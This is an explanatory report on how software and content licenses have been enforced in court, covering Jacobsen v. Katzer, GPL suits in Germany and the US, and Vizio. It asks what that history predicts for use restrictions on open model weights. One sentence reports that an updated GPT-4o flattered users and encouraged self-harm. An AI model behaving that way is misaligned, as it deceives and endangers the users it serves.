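# What License Enforcement History Predicts for Use Restrictions on Open Model Weights

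## Licenses, model weights and what enforcement takes

A license is the owner's permission for other people to copy, change or share a work, usually on terms. A public license offers that permission to anyone, with no negotiation and often no record of who accepted it. Programmers have released software this way since the 1980s, and writers and photographers have used Creative Commons licenses since the early 2000s. AI developers now do the same with models. Besides requiring credit, many model licenses forbid harassment, weapons work or commercial use, and require anyone who alters the model to pass the same terms on. Few owners have tried to enforce such terms on a model. The older licenses have a much longer record of violations and owners' responses, which is the best available guide to which of the newer restrictions will hold.

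### Weights, derivative models and copies that nobody can recall

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that its training produces, often billions of them. A computer can run the model with the weights and a modest amount of code. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Most such models are not open source in the programmer's sense, because developers usually withhold the training code and data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

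Anyone who has the weights can make a derivative model from them. The *Hub documentation* of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists four kinds of derivative. A fine-tuned model has been trained further on additional data, which changes the weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to work alongside the originals, which stay unchanged. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. A quantized model stores the weights less precisely so that it fits on a cheaper machine. The uploader names the parent model in a field on the model's page, and leaving that field blank hides the most obvious link between the derivative and the license it came with.

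Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI put the earlier version back. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases. At the time of that comparison, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A site such as Hugging Face or GitHub can delete its own copy of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such deletion as a real barrier to casual misusers, though a determined person can still find the model on another site or on somebody's disk.

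A developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit requests, investigate abuse and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these among the controls a developer loses over each copy that leaves its servers. The developer can still search for derivatives that people post publicly and hide identifying marks in a model's weights or output. But such marks are harder to sustain in open weights than in a hosted service, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), and neither method lets a developer see private use. A company that publishes weights therefore has to detect a breach without access to the user's systems, and then persuade or compel a stranger to stop.

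### Four kinds of license

Public licenses impose different conditions on the people who accept them. Four kinds are relevant here, each with a well-known example.

| Kind | Example | Words from the license | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT License | "to deal in the Software without restriction" | Keep the copyright and license notices |
| Copyleft | GNU General Public License, version 3 | "license the entire work, as a whole, under this License" | Offer any version they distribute on the same terms, with source code |
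| Noncommercial | Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0 | "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation" | Keep their use within that definition, and give credit |
| Behavioral-use | CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the license of the image model Stable Diffusion | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | Avoid this and every other use on a list, and bind later users to the list |

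Some developers list forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the license makes binding. A pass-through clause obliges users to impose the same restrictions on anyone who receives the work from them. Behavioral-use licenses pass on prohibitions this way, and copyleft uses the same mechanism to pass on freedoms to copy and modify. The two are hard to combine because the Open Source Definition, which permissive and copyleft software licenses meet, rules out discrimination against fields of endeavor, and the GNU license bars anyone from adding further restrictions.

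Most popular open-weight models have permissive licenses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. It classes 61.4% as permissively licensed and lists an acceptable use policy for 21.2%. The policy count excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but it releases most of the models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and neither the license nor the model's page mentions the policy. Chae and colleagues doubt that a policy published this way binds anyone.

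The kinds also differ in where a breach happens. A company that strips the notices from MIT-licensed code, or withholds required source code from its customers, does so in a product it distributes, which outsiders can inspect. Someone can use a model to write abusive messages privately, on a laptop at home. Noncommercial terms fall in between, since a business may advertise its product without mentioning the model inside.

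### Condition and covenant: *Jacobsen v. Katzer*

An owner's remedies for a breach depend on whether the broken term is a condition or a covenant, a distinction from contract law. A condition limits the permission itself, so copying without meeting it is copyright infringement. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission. The permission survives if the promise is broken, and the owner can sue only for breach of contract. The leading American case on how this distinction applies to public licenses concerned software for model trains.

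Robert Jacobsen managed the Java Model Railroad Interface project, an open source group that wrote DecoderPro, a program for setting up the chips that control model trains. Anyone could download it free under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company, Kamind, sold a competing program, Decoder Commander, and admitted that it included parts copied from DecoderPro. Kamind had left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the pointer to the license, the original source of the files and any description of its changes. Jacobsen sued for infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to stop the copying while the case went on. The federal trial court in San Francisco refused in 2007. It read the license as "intentionally broad" and the duty to give credit as only a contractual promise. Courts in that circuit presumed irreparable harm, which an injunction requires,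 when infringement was likely but not when a contract was breached.

The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which heard the appeal because the dispute began over a patent, vacated that decision in August 2008. Judge Hochberg (2008), in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, relied first on the license's wording. The Artistic License is meant to "state the conditions" for copying, and it grants the rights to modify and distribute "provided that" the user does certain things, a phrase that normally marks a condition under California contract law. Katzer had argued that someone who gives his software away has no economic interest for copyright to protect. Hochberg answered that the notices brought an economic benefit without any payment, because they sent users back to the project, where some might improve the code. She added that damages for a missing credit line can only be guessed at, so such restrictions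 might mean nothing without injunctions to enforce them. Both sides had conceded at oral argument that there might be no way to calculate any contract damages.

The ruling made injunctions available to open source authors, but Jacobsen did not get one straight away. The trial court denied his motion again because the Supreme Court had meanwhile raised the standard for preliminary injunctions, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *Jacobsen v. Katzer Open Source Licensor Prevails on Summary Judgment Motions* (2010). In December 2009 the court found that Katzer had infringed, and it let the claim for damages go forward because the contributors' work had monetary value even if the program had no price. Katzer then agreed to pay $100,000 in a settlement, according to Neuburger's *Landmark Open Source Lawsuit Ends with Settlement* (2010). The Northern District of California's *Stipulated Permanent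 Injunction* (2010) barred him from copying, modifying or distributing the project's material. The case took about four years, even though Katzer had admitted the copying.

A later case limited when breaking a license term infringes copyright. Blizzard Entertainment's terms of use for the online game *World of Warcraft* forbade players to use bots. MDY Industries sold a bot, Glider, which played the early levels automatically, and took in $3.5 million from about 120,000 licenses. Blizzard argued that players who ran Glider broke the terms and therefore infringed its copyright. Judge Callahan (2010), in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, rejected the argument for the Ninth Circuit, whose law the *Jacobsen* court had been applying. Nothing in the terms made the license depend on obeying the ban, and where the wording is unclear courts prefer to find a covenant. Callahan also required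 that the breach involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. Glider neither altered nor copied the game. Without this requirement, she reasoned, any software company could turn conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in its license.

The opinion gives the example of a player who harasses another with unwanted messages, which may break Blizzard's terms but does not infringe copyright. Most behavioral-use clauses forbid this sort of conduct. If copyright protects weights, which no court has settled, a duty to include the license text when redistributing a model looks like the condition in *Jacobsen*. A ban on harassment looks much more like Blizzard's ban on bots, even if the drafter puts "provided that" in front of it.

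### What a copyright owner can win

Owners want their terms to count as conditions because copyright law offers stronger remedies than contract law. Contract damages generally cover only the loss the breach caused, and that loss is hard to show for a work that anyone may download free. Copyright law adds injunctions, seizure of infringing copies and, at the court's discretion, legal costs. It also reaches people who never agreed to the contract, which matters when a model passes through several hands.

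In the US, copyright owners who cannot prove a loss can still claim statutory damages. Under the U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, they may choose an award of $750 to $30,000 per work, with the amount set at what the court considers just. The court may award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer proves that they had no reason to know they were infringing. These limits apply to each work regardless of the number of copies, so a company that willfully ships one model inside a million devices would face at most $150,000 in statutory damages for that model. A large company has more to fear from the alternative, a claim for the owner's actual losses plus the infringer's profits. To establish those profits, the owner has to prove only the infringer's gross revenue, and the infringer must prove any deductions.

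The owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement until the US Copyright Office has registered it, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in 2019. The owner can then recover for infringement that occurred before or after registration, according to the passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019). The rule for statutory damages and attorney's fees is stricter. Under section 412 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, an owner gets neither for an infringement that began after publication but before registration, unless the work was registered within three months of publication. Jacobsen had not registered his code when Katzer copied it, so he had no claim to statutory damages. Foreign developers, including the Chinese companies that publish many of the leading open models, can sue in the United States without registering first,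 but section 412 still applies to them. To be sure of keeping these remedies, both American and foreign developers need to register within three months of release.

### What enforcement needs

Enforcing any of these terms in court requires four things. Someone has to detect the breach. Someone with standing, meaning the right to bring that particular claim, has to be willing to pursue it. The claim needs a legal basis in copyright or contract. The remedy has to be worth the trouble.

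Jacobsen had the first three, and most of his difficulty was with the remedy. Katzer's copying was in a product sold publicly in a small hobby market, Jacobsen owned the copyright, and he was stubborn enough to litigate for years. Blizzard had strong means of detection. Players had to connect to its servers, and a program called Warden scanned their computers for bots before letting them connect and again during play. The company also said it received 465,000 complaints about bots in a little over three years. Even so, MDY rewrote Glider to evade Warden and charged customers five dollars a month for extra protection from detection. A publisher of open weights has no server that users must connect to, so it has much less ability to detect violations than Blizzard had.

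Behavioral-use clauses also have a standing problem. Under the U.S. Code, only the owner of the exclusive right at issue may sue for infringement. Someone who receives abuse written by a model owns no right in its weights. The developer does, but may have suffered no loss and may not want to pay for a lawsuit over a stranger's injury. The owner has more reason to enforce a noncommercial clause, because it would like to sell the license that the infringer failed to buy.

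Hosts, customers and peers can put pressure on a violator without going to court. A copyright owner can send a takedown notice to the site that stores the material, and the site has a strong reason to comply because US law protects it from damages if it removes the material promptly. Sites can also delete a model under their own rules, regardless of copyright. A corporate customer may refuse to buy software with a doubtful license, and programmers may shame a company that uses their work without credit. This pressure works only if someone detects the violation, and only on violators who have an account, a sale or a reputation to lose.

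### The expected cost of a breach

From the violator's side these requirements turn into a sum:

*expected cost of a breach = chance of detection × chance of pursuit × chance of losing × loss*

Each chance assumes the previous step has happened. Someone who cares only about money will comply when this figure exceeds the cost of complying. In the first column below, an anonymous individual uses a model at home to write abusive messages that its license forbids. In the second, a large company builds a product on a model without giving the credit its license requires. All numbers are illustrative.

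| | Anonymous individual | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 1% | 60% |
| Chance of pursuit | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of losing | 50% | 60% |
| Loss | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Expected cost of the breach | $0.50 | $900,000 |
| Cost of complying | $100 | $20,000 |

The individual has almost nothing to fear, and the company would be foolish not to add the credit line. The company's expected cost depends heavily on the size of the loss, which here covers an injunction against a product already on sale, a claim on its profits and the legal bills. If the worst outcome were one award of statutory damages at the $150,000 maximum, the expected cost would drop to $27,000, barely more than the cost of complying. The cost of complying matters as much. If the license forbids commercial use and the product would earn $2 million, an expected cost of $900,000 no longer deters the company,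 which will either take the risk or offer to pay for a separate license.

Pressure outside the courts adds to the expected cost of a violation. If the company has a 60% chance of being detected, and then a 50% chance that customers react in a way that costs it $1 million, its expected cost rises by $300,000 even without a lawsuit. This added cost is close to zero for the individual, who has no customers and has uploaded nothing for a host to remove.

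People do not calculate like this. Many obey licenses out of habit or principle, large companies have lawyers who dislike any breach, and many violators have never read the terms. The calculation still helps show which of its parts a change would affect. Raising the individual's loss from $5,000 to the statutory maximum of $150,000 increases the expected cost from 50 cents to $15, still far below the $100 cost of complying. Heavier penalties do little to deter people from breaking a clause in private when they are unlikely to be caught.

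## How the GNU General Public License was enforced against device makers

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known copyleft license. It covers Linux, the free operating system inside many routers, televisions and storage boxes. A company may sell such a device without paying the programmers anything. In return, version 2 of the license, which governs the core of the system (the Linux kernel), requires the company to include the license text and to give customers either the source code or a written offer of it. These requirements don't apply to someone who only runs the software at home. In the early 2000s many manufacturers shipped Linux with neither the license text nor the source code or an offer of it, and a few programmers set out to make them comply.

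### Harald Welte and the first German rulings

Harald Welte, a German programmer, led the team behind netfilter/iptables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In late 2003 he found several companies distributing it in breach of the GPL. Most of his letters went unanswered. His lawyer Jaeger (2010) recalled in *Enforcement of the GNU GPL in Germany and Europe* that other companies negotiated for so long that the product was no longer on sale by the time they published its source code. Welte turned to formal legal demands, and in January 2004 he launched gpl-violations.org to gather reports of violations and pursue them.

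The first court order concerned Sitecom, a Dutch maker of network equipment. Its website offered German customers firmware (the software stored inside a device) for a wireless router. The firmware contained netfilter/iptables, including modules that Welte had written alone, but Sitecom neither provided the source code nor mentioned the GPL. Welte sent a warning letter on March 18, 2004. Sitecom's German subsidiary would not sign the declaration he demanded. The company told Out-Law, a legal news service, that the draft declaration amounted to an admission of guilt and made it liable for unlimited costs. Welte applied for a preliminary injunction on April 1, and a Munich court granted it the next day. The injunction barred the subsidiary from distributing the software unless it named the GPL, attached the license text and made the source code available for free.

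The subsidiary objected that it was only a support company and that its Dutch parent did the distributing. The District Court of Munich I (2004) upheld the injunction in May. The judges relied on section 4 of the GPL, under which anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the license, so any further distribution infringes copyright. An American appeals court reached the same result for a different license four years later in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. The Munich judges did not find the automatic loss harsh, because a violator can regain the license at any time by complying.

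D-Link, a Taiwanese manufacturer, resisted more strongly. Its German subsidiary sold a network storage device without the license text or source code. Welte bought one for €141.34, examined its firmware and identified three parts of the Linux kernel. Werner Almesberger and David Woodhouse had written those parts and transferred exclusive rights to Welte by contract, which gave him standing. D-Link signed a declaration that it would stop but refused to pay his expenses. Its lawyers wrote that they did not consider the GPL legally binding, according to *gpl-violations.org project prevails in court case on GPL violation by D-Link* (2006).

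D-Link argued that the GPL violated antitrust law, that Almesberger and Woodhouse were only co-authors, that a mere distributor could not know what was inside the device, and that Welte had obtained his evidence by something close to illegal decompilation. The Frankfurt court ruled against D-Link in September 2006. *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court* (Terekhov, 2006) reproduces an unofficial translation of the judgment. The court presumed that the two programmers were authors because the source code named them as such, and D-Link produced nothing to rebut this. Welte had listed text in the firmware that matched the kernel's source code, and D-Link had no other explanation for the matches. The judges added that an invalid GPL would not have helped D-Link, because the company would then have had no permission to copy the programs.

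D-Link had to pay €2,871.44 of the €3,188.44 Welte had sought for the purchase, the analysis and his lawyer. It also had to disclose how many of the devices it had bought and sold, who supplied them and which businesses had bought them. Welte did not ask for damages.

*About the gpl-violations.org project* reports that the project had closed 100 cases by June 2006 and counted every one as a legal success, in or out of court. Welte, replying to the editor of the Linux news site LWN in *you forgot about gpl-violations* (corbet, 2012), put the total at more than 200, with no more than ten open at once because the project had so few people. These are the project's own counts, and it published few details. Because it chose its cases, its record shows little about the many manufacturers it never reached. The project has been dormant since 2014.

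### From a user's report to a source release

A typical case began with a tip. Jaeger explains that many people helped because they wanted the source code of devices they owned so they could modify the software. Copyleft thus gave device owners a personal reason to look for violations, which a ban on harassment or weapons work does not.

Next, someone had to prove that the device contained GPL code. Manufacturers often posted firmware updates on their websites, and volunteers searched these files for text such as error messages and copyright notices, which remains after source code is compiled into a runnable program. Otherwise, an expert could open the device, find a connection on the circuit board and copy the firmware from it. Some manufacturers encrypted their firmware to hide the GPL code, but skilled volunteers still found it. Jaeger once found evidence without any tools, when the seat-back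 screen on his flight displayed the usual Linux startup text, including a client's copyright notice.

A lawyer then sent the company a letter describing the violation and demanding a signed promise to stop distributing the product unless each copy came with the license text and the complete source code. The company could go on selling once it complied. The lawyer also asked the company to cover enforcement costs and to name its supplier and business customers, so that the project could trace the same violation through the supply chain.

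Negotiations were often about whether the published code was complete. Manufacturers left out older versions, released only the files they had changed, or omitted the scripts needed to build and install the software. The talks had to be short because German courts grant preliminary injunctions only in urgent matters, and the Munich courts stopped treating a case as urgent one month after the copyright owner learned of the infringement. According to Jaeger, the vast majority of violators signed and paid the costs.

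Other cases went to court. In May 2012, volunteers at a workshop in Berlin tested devices, found a GPL violation in a media player sold by a German company, Fantec, and passed the results to gpl-violations.org. Fantec at first denied the violation. Compliance engineers from gpl-violations.org and the Free Software Foundation Europe, the nonprofit that had run the workshop, then proved that the player contained iptables, that the source code Fantec had provided did not, and that the software on the device had a different compilation date. In 2013 the Regional Court of Hamburg ordered Fantec to pay a penalty and legal costs and to disclose its distribution chain. The court held that a seller must check for itself and may not rely on its suppliers' assurances (Welte, 2016).

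### The BusyBox suits in the United States

American enforcement centered on BusyBox, a small program that combines many standard Unix commands and is therefore popular in cheap devices. The Software Freedom Law Center, a nonprofit law firm founded in 2005, represented two BusyBox developers and sued Monsoon Multimedia on September 20, 2007, as it announced in *SFLC Files First Ever U.S. GPL Violation Lawsuit* (2007). Monsoon soon said publicly that it was negotiating to comply. The lawyers refused to drop the case in exchange for compliance alone because, The Register (2007) reported, companies would have no reason to obey the GPL if they could escape a lawsuit by complying late.

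The parties settled within six weeks. Two later defendants, Xterasys and High-Gain Antennas, accepted terms that became typical. Each published its source code, appointed an open source compliance officer, agreed to inform earlier customers of their rights and paid an undisclosed sum. Xterasys also had to stop distributing BusyBox until the Software Freedom Law Center confirmed that the published code was complete.

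By December 2009 the Software Freedom Law Center had handled more than a hundred compliance matters and sued six companies, including Verizon and Cisco. It then sued 14 companies together on behalf of the BusyBox developer Erik Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that houses BusyBox and other projects. The products at issue included Samsung televisions and a Blu-ray player that Best Buy sold under its own brand. According to the announcement *Best Buy, Samsung, Westinghouse, And Eleven Other Brands Named In SFLC Lawsuit* (2009), the firm had confirmed violations in nearly 20 products, and each defendant had ignored its requests for source code or failed to respond meaningfully.

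The docket of *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc. et al*, in the Southern District of New York, shows how such a suit proceeds. Nine of the 14 defendants had left the case by mid-January 2011. Most left without prejudice, meaning that the owners could sue again, and without either side paying the other's court costs. These entries would not show any private settlement payment. Humax, a maker of television receivers, asked for more time partly because its parent company was in Korea and the code had to be investigated across a language barrier. The last filing came in September 2012, almost three years after the first. The Conservancy wrote in *Previous Copyleft Litigation* that it settles a suit only when it believes full compliance has been achieved or is imminent.

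Westinghouse Digital Electronics, a television maker, stopped defending itself. In June 2010 its lawyers told the court that the company had gone through liquidation under California law and asked to withdraw. On July 27 Judge Shira Scheindlin entered a default judgment against it. She awarded $30,000 in statutory damages and tripled that to $90,000 because Westinghouse had knowingly continued distributing BusyBox after the copyright owners notified it, Out-Law reported. She also ordered Westinghouse to hand over its remaining televisions containing BusyBox, which the owners planned to give to charity. In August she added $47,685 for lawyers' fees and costs, bringing the total to $137,685.

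The BusyBox default judgment was the first time a US court had permanently barred a GPL violator from distributing the software, according to the Conservancy's announcement, *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010). It is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other side. Collecting the money was also difficult. The copyright owners tried to add to the case the association that had taken over the defendant's assets and a new company, Westinghouse Digital LLC, that carried on the brand. In November 2010 Judge Scheindlin refused to add the association and said she would consider adding the new company only after a hearing on whether it had really continued the old business. Three months later the owners asked her to hold the original defendant in contempt.

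### Why most violators complied and few paid damages

Most violators gained little by resisting. A device maker with products in shops faced an injunction that could halt sales within days, while compliance usually meant publishing code that it already had, or could get from its supplier, and adding the license text to the package. Linux Today's *SFLC tech director finds one new GPL violator every day* reported that Bradley Kuhn, the Software Freedom Law Center's technical director, considered most violations accidental. The enforcers mainly wanted the source code. In 2006 Welte remarked that D-Link could be thankful he had never asked for damages, and wondered whether it deserved such mild treatment.

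A missing license file or credit line in a product built on a model is as easy to fix as the GPL violations of device makers. A violation of a ban on commercial use is harder to fix, so the high settlement rate in GPL cases is a poor guide to enforcing noncommercial clauses.

Owners who did ask for damages had to put a figure on them. Jaeger lists three ways to do so under German law: the actual loss, the infringer's profits, and the license fee that the parties would reasonably have agreed on. The third method was at issue in a case against a German university that had offered its students and staff a Wi-Fi program without the GPL text or source code. The university withdrew the program after a warning letter but refused to pay damages or the programmer's legal fees. A court in Bochum ruled in 2016 that it owed damages based on a hypothetical license fee. The appeal court in Hamm disagreed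 in June 2017. It confirmed the infringement but set the fee at zero, because a user who complied with the GPL would have paid nothing and the programmer had not sold that version under a commercial license. Wolters Kluwer's *Germany* (2017) criticized the ruling as too strict, since the method does not require that the infringer would have bought a license.

### Patrick McHardy and the enforcement principles

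Patrick McHardy, another former netfilter contributor, found a way to profit from GPL enforcement without proving any loss. He sent companies the same kind of letter as Welte, often over minor faults such as incomplete credits, a badly worded source code offer or a customer agreement that conflicted with the GPL. According to The IPKat (2019), an intellectual property blog, his sole purpose was to get a signed promise to comply, with a penalty for every future violation. The penalties were payable to McHardy personally. Since few products comply in every detail, a company that signed was likely to breach its promise eventually, which would give McHardy a contract claim for a fixed sum.

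Germany suited GPL enforcement because its courts decide requests for injunctions quickly. The law firm CMS's *Open Source Compliance* describes a shift there from enforcement by communities to enforcement by individuals, with scores of court proceedings under way. One target, the electronics company Geniatech, defended itself successfully, and *Opposing the Monetization of Linux* explains how other companies could do the same.

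Welte attended a hearing in the Geniatech case. He complained that manufacturers had failed to solve a simple problem in almost 15 years of court cases, but he argued that enforcement should aim only at compliance. If large penalties were needed to make large corporations comply, he thought someone should collect those penalties openly.

In 2015 the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, issued the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement. The principles make compliance the goal, treat lawsuits as a last resort and rule out putting financial gain first. In October 2017 a group of Linux kernel developers published an enforcement statement that adopted a grace period from version 3 of the GPL. Under it, a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of notice gets the license back permanently.

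The grace period addressed a weakness in version 2, under which the license ends with the first breach and each of the kernel's many copyright owners could in theory demand a separate settlement. The statement binds only the developers who signed it, so it could not stop someone like McHardy. Model weights usually have a single corporate owner, which makes this kind of opportunism less likely, although a chain of fine-tuned derivatives could add owners.

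### *Hellwig v. VMware*

With funding from the Conservancy, the longtime kernel developer Christoph Hellwig brought a more ambitious claim in Hamburg in 2015 against VMware, which sells software that lets one computer run several operating systems. Hellwig argued that VMware had combined parts of Linux with its own closed-source kernel and therefore owed its customers the source code of the combined work. As of 2010, Jaeger had seen no court case on how far copyleft extends into software built on GPL code, and he suspected that the uncertainty was discouraging lawsuits.

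The Hamburg courts did not settle that question either. The trial court dismissed the case in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown precisely which of his contributions were in VMware's product and why copyright protected them. The appeal court agreed in 2019, and Hellwig did not take the case further. Thousands of people have edited the kernel, often changing a few lines in a file that somebody else wrote, so proving ownership of a particular passage is hard. Welte avoided this problem against D-Link by relying on three programs, each with an identifiable original author.

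An AI developer can prove much more easily that it trained a model, though it still faces the unsettled question of copyright in weights.

### Damages in Paris and a router in Berlin

The largest award came from France. Entr'ouvert, a small software company, publishes Lasso, a library that lets people sign in to several online services with one account. It offers Lasso under the GPL or, for a fee, under a commercial license (Meeker, 2024, *French Court Issues Damages Award for Violation of GPL*). In 2005 the telecom company Orange won a French government contract and delivered, under its own terms, an identity management system that included Lasso. Entr'ouvert sued in 2011.

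French courts first treated Entr'ouvert's dispute with Orange as a contract matter and declined to hear the infringement claim. In 2021 the Paris appeal court confirmed that approach but ordered Orange to pay €150,000 for parasitism, a French claim against businesses that free-ride on another's work (Paris Court of Appeal, 2024). France's highest civil court overturned the refusal to hear the infringement claim in October 2022, and on February 14, 2024 the appeal court held that Orange had infringed Entr'ouvert's copyright.

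The court awarded €500,000 in compensation, €150,000 for moral damage (harm to the author's reputation) and €150,000 for Orange's profits, according to DLA Piper's *Wake-up call for open source users* (2024). These sums add up to €800,000, but the law firm put the total at over €900,000. The earlier award for parasitism may account for the difference.

Unlike the Wi-Fi programmer in Hamm, Entr'ouvert sold commercial licenses for the same software, so it could point to the price that Orange had avoided paying. Jaeger had predicted in 2010 that owners who sell such licenses would find it easy to prove their losses. AI developers who publish weights for noncommercial use and sell commercial licenses are in a similar position. They would still need patience, because the Orange case took 13 years, which Interoperable Europe's *Entre'Ouvert v/s Orange, or David v/s Goliath* (2024) attributes to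 an attempt at mediation followed by repeated appeals.

In a more recent German case, Sebastian Steck sued the Berlin router maker AVM in 2023 because it had not supplied everything needed to install modified software on a router he had bought. The case concerned a library under the Lesser GPL, a milder copyleft license. Steck obtained code rather than damages. AVM provided the installation scripts, and the case ended in his favor in June 2024. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which had funded the lawsuit, announced the result in January 2025 after AVM chose not to appeal (*SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers*, 2025). Steck sued as a customer rather than as someone who wrote the code, and *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio* concerns whether an American customer can do the same.

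### How often ordinary software complies

Enforcement records are weak evidence of how many companies obey the GPL, because enforcers choose whom to pursue. They do allow a rough estimate of a violator's chance of being pursued. Kuhn reported finding a new violator every day, or about 365 a year. The Software Freedom Law Center handled a little over a hundred matters in its first four or five years, perhaps 25 a year. If Kuhn's daily find was typical, the firm took up about one violation in 15. The true share was probably lower, because Kuhn was only one person looking.

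Measuring violations directly requires examining the products themselves. For *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale* (2017), Ruian Duan and colleagues ran a tool called OSSPolice on 1.6 million free Android apps. The tool matched features such as text strings and function names against a large collection of open source code. It flagged more than 40,000 potential violations of the GPL and of the AGPL, a stricter version for software that people use over a network. That is about 2.5% of the apps, but calculating a violation rate would require the number of apps that contained copyleft code. The matches also don't show whether an app's maker had bought a commercial license or would supply the source code on request.

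*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies of what programmers publish in public collections and adds its own measurement. The first three rows below are package registries, from which programmers download ready-made components.

| Software | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Maven (mainly Java packages) | Incomplete license information | 14.91% |
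| PyPI (Python packages) | Incomplete license information | 13.43% |
| NPM (JavaScript packages) | Incomplete license information | 7.3% |
| GitHub projects | No license file | 34% |
| GitHub projects | License terms not fully declared | 50% |
| 16,408 GitHub applications with permissive licenses | License text and copyright notice both present | 74.2% |

The registry and GitHub figures in the first five rows measure license documentation. Programmers who publish their own code without a license file break nobody's terms, although other people have no clear permission to use that code. A package that copies someone else's code and drops the license may well be in breach. The percentages do not separate these two cases or distinguish copyleft from permissive licenses, and breaches of the two license types have different consequences.

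For the last row, Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub for Python applications that load AI models and selected those with at least one star and an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD license. A scanner then compared their files with a library of over 32,000 license texts and counted a license as present if at least 90% of its wording was there. The 74.2% figure shows that most of these developers include their own license properly, but not whether they comply with the licenses of the components they use. Applications built on AI models also may not represent software in general.

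None of these methods would have detected Fantec's violation. The company had published source code, and only a comparison with the software running on its media player revealed that the code was out of date and incomplete. Volunteers and compliance engineers had to make such comparisons by hand for each device, so the share of devices that fully comply with the GPL remains unknown.

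## Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio and the question of who may sue

Sebastian Steck got his router's code through a German court as a customer, without having written any of it. Since 2021 the Software Freedom Conservancy has been trying to establish the same right for American customers by suing Vizio, a smart television maker that Walmart bought in December 2024. Only a copyright owner can sue for infringement in the United States. The Linux kernel had an estimated 20,000 or more contributors by 2020, but very few of them have gone to court. If buyers could sue as well, enforcement would no longer depend on finding an owner with the time and money to act.

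### From the first report to the lawsuit

The Conservancy received its first report about Vizio in 2012 and a couple more over the next six years, according to *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*, a talk by its director of compliance, Gingerich. Users had found neither source code nor an offer of it with their televisions. In spring 2018 the Conservancy bought a set, confirmed that it ran Linux and other GPL software, and found no source code in the box. In August it wrote to Vizio's chief technology officer and general counsel, and Vizio promised the complete code by the end of the year.

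Vizio sent a first version of the source code in January 2019, but it lacked files needed for compiling. Vizio sent six versions in all, and the Conservancy replied to each with a detailed report. None would fully compile, according to the Conservancy's complaint, which PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* summarizes. After a call in December 2019 that included Vizio's chip supplier, a Vizio representative wrote in January 2020 that the supplier might have more within weeks. The Conservancy followed up six times over the next five months and got no reply. In July 2021 it bought three newer models and found no source code with any of them. It sued on October 19 in the Superior Court of Orange County, California.

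Vizio has published code since then, but in early 2026 Gingerich listed several remaining problems. The television contained eight kernel modules (add-on pieces of Linux) for which Vizio had supplied no source, although most of them carried a GPL label. Some of the files Vizio did supply were marked confidential and proprietary, which conflicts with the GPL. Its build scripts ran for several hours and left more than a million files, with no explanation of what they were or how to install them. Gingerich contrasted this with Samsung's instructions for one of its televisions, which explain step by step how to load rebuilt software from a USB stick, though other people's analyses suggested to him that newer Samsung sets do not comply.

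Gingerich said he did not know why Vizio held out. A supplier might be withholding files, or Vizio might want to keep control of its televisions. That control is worth a lot to the company, which reported a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data in 2022 and only $15 million from hardware. One program on the set identifies what the owner is watching so that Vizio can sell the information, and it uses a library under the Lesser GPL. Vizio may have more to lose by publishing code than most of the device makers in earlier cases, which lost little by doing so.

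The Conservancy seeks specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires, which here means handing over the complete source code. Gingerich explained that it asked for no money partly to show the judge that no payment would replace the code.

### The buyer as a third-party beneficiary

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. The main exception covers a third-party beneficiary, someone outside the contract whom the parties meant to benefit. In the classic American example, *Seaver v. Ransom*, Judge Beman promised his dying wife that he would leave her niece Marion a certain amount in his will, but he did not. Mrs. Beman's estate could have sued, but it would have paid all the costs while Marion received the money. Marion therefore needed her own right to sue.

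The Conservancy argues that Vizio accepted the Linux programmers' terms by distributing their software, and that one of those terms was a promise to give source code to anyone who receives the software. On this argument, the programmers are in Mrs. Beman's position and the buyer of a television is in the niece's.

California courts decide whether an outsider to a contract may sue under it by applying a three-part test from *Goonewardene v. ADP*, a 2019 decision of the state's supreme court. The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract, providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the parties, and allowing the suit must be consistent with the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio has not disputed the first two parts, so the argument has been about the third.

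### Why the federal court sent the case back

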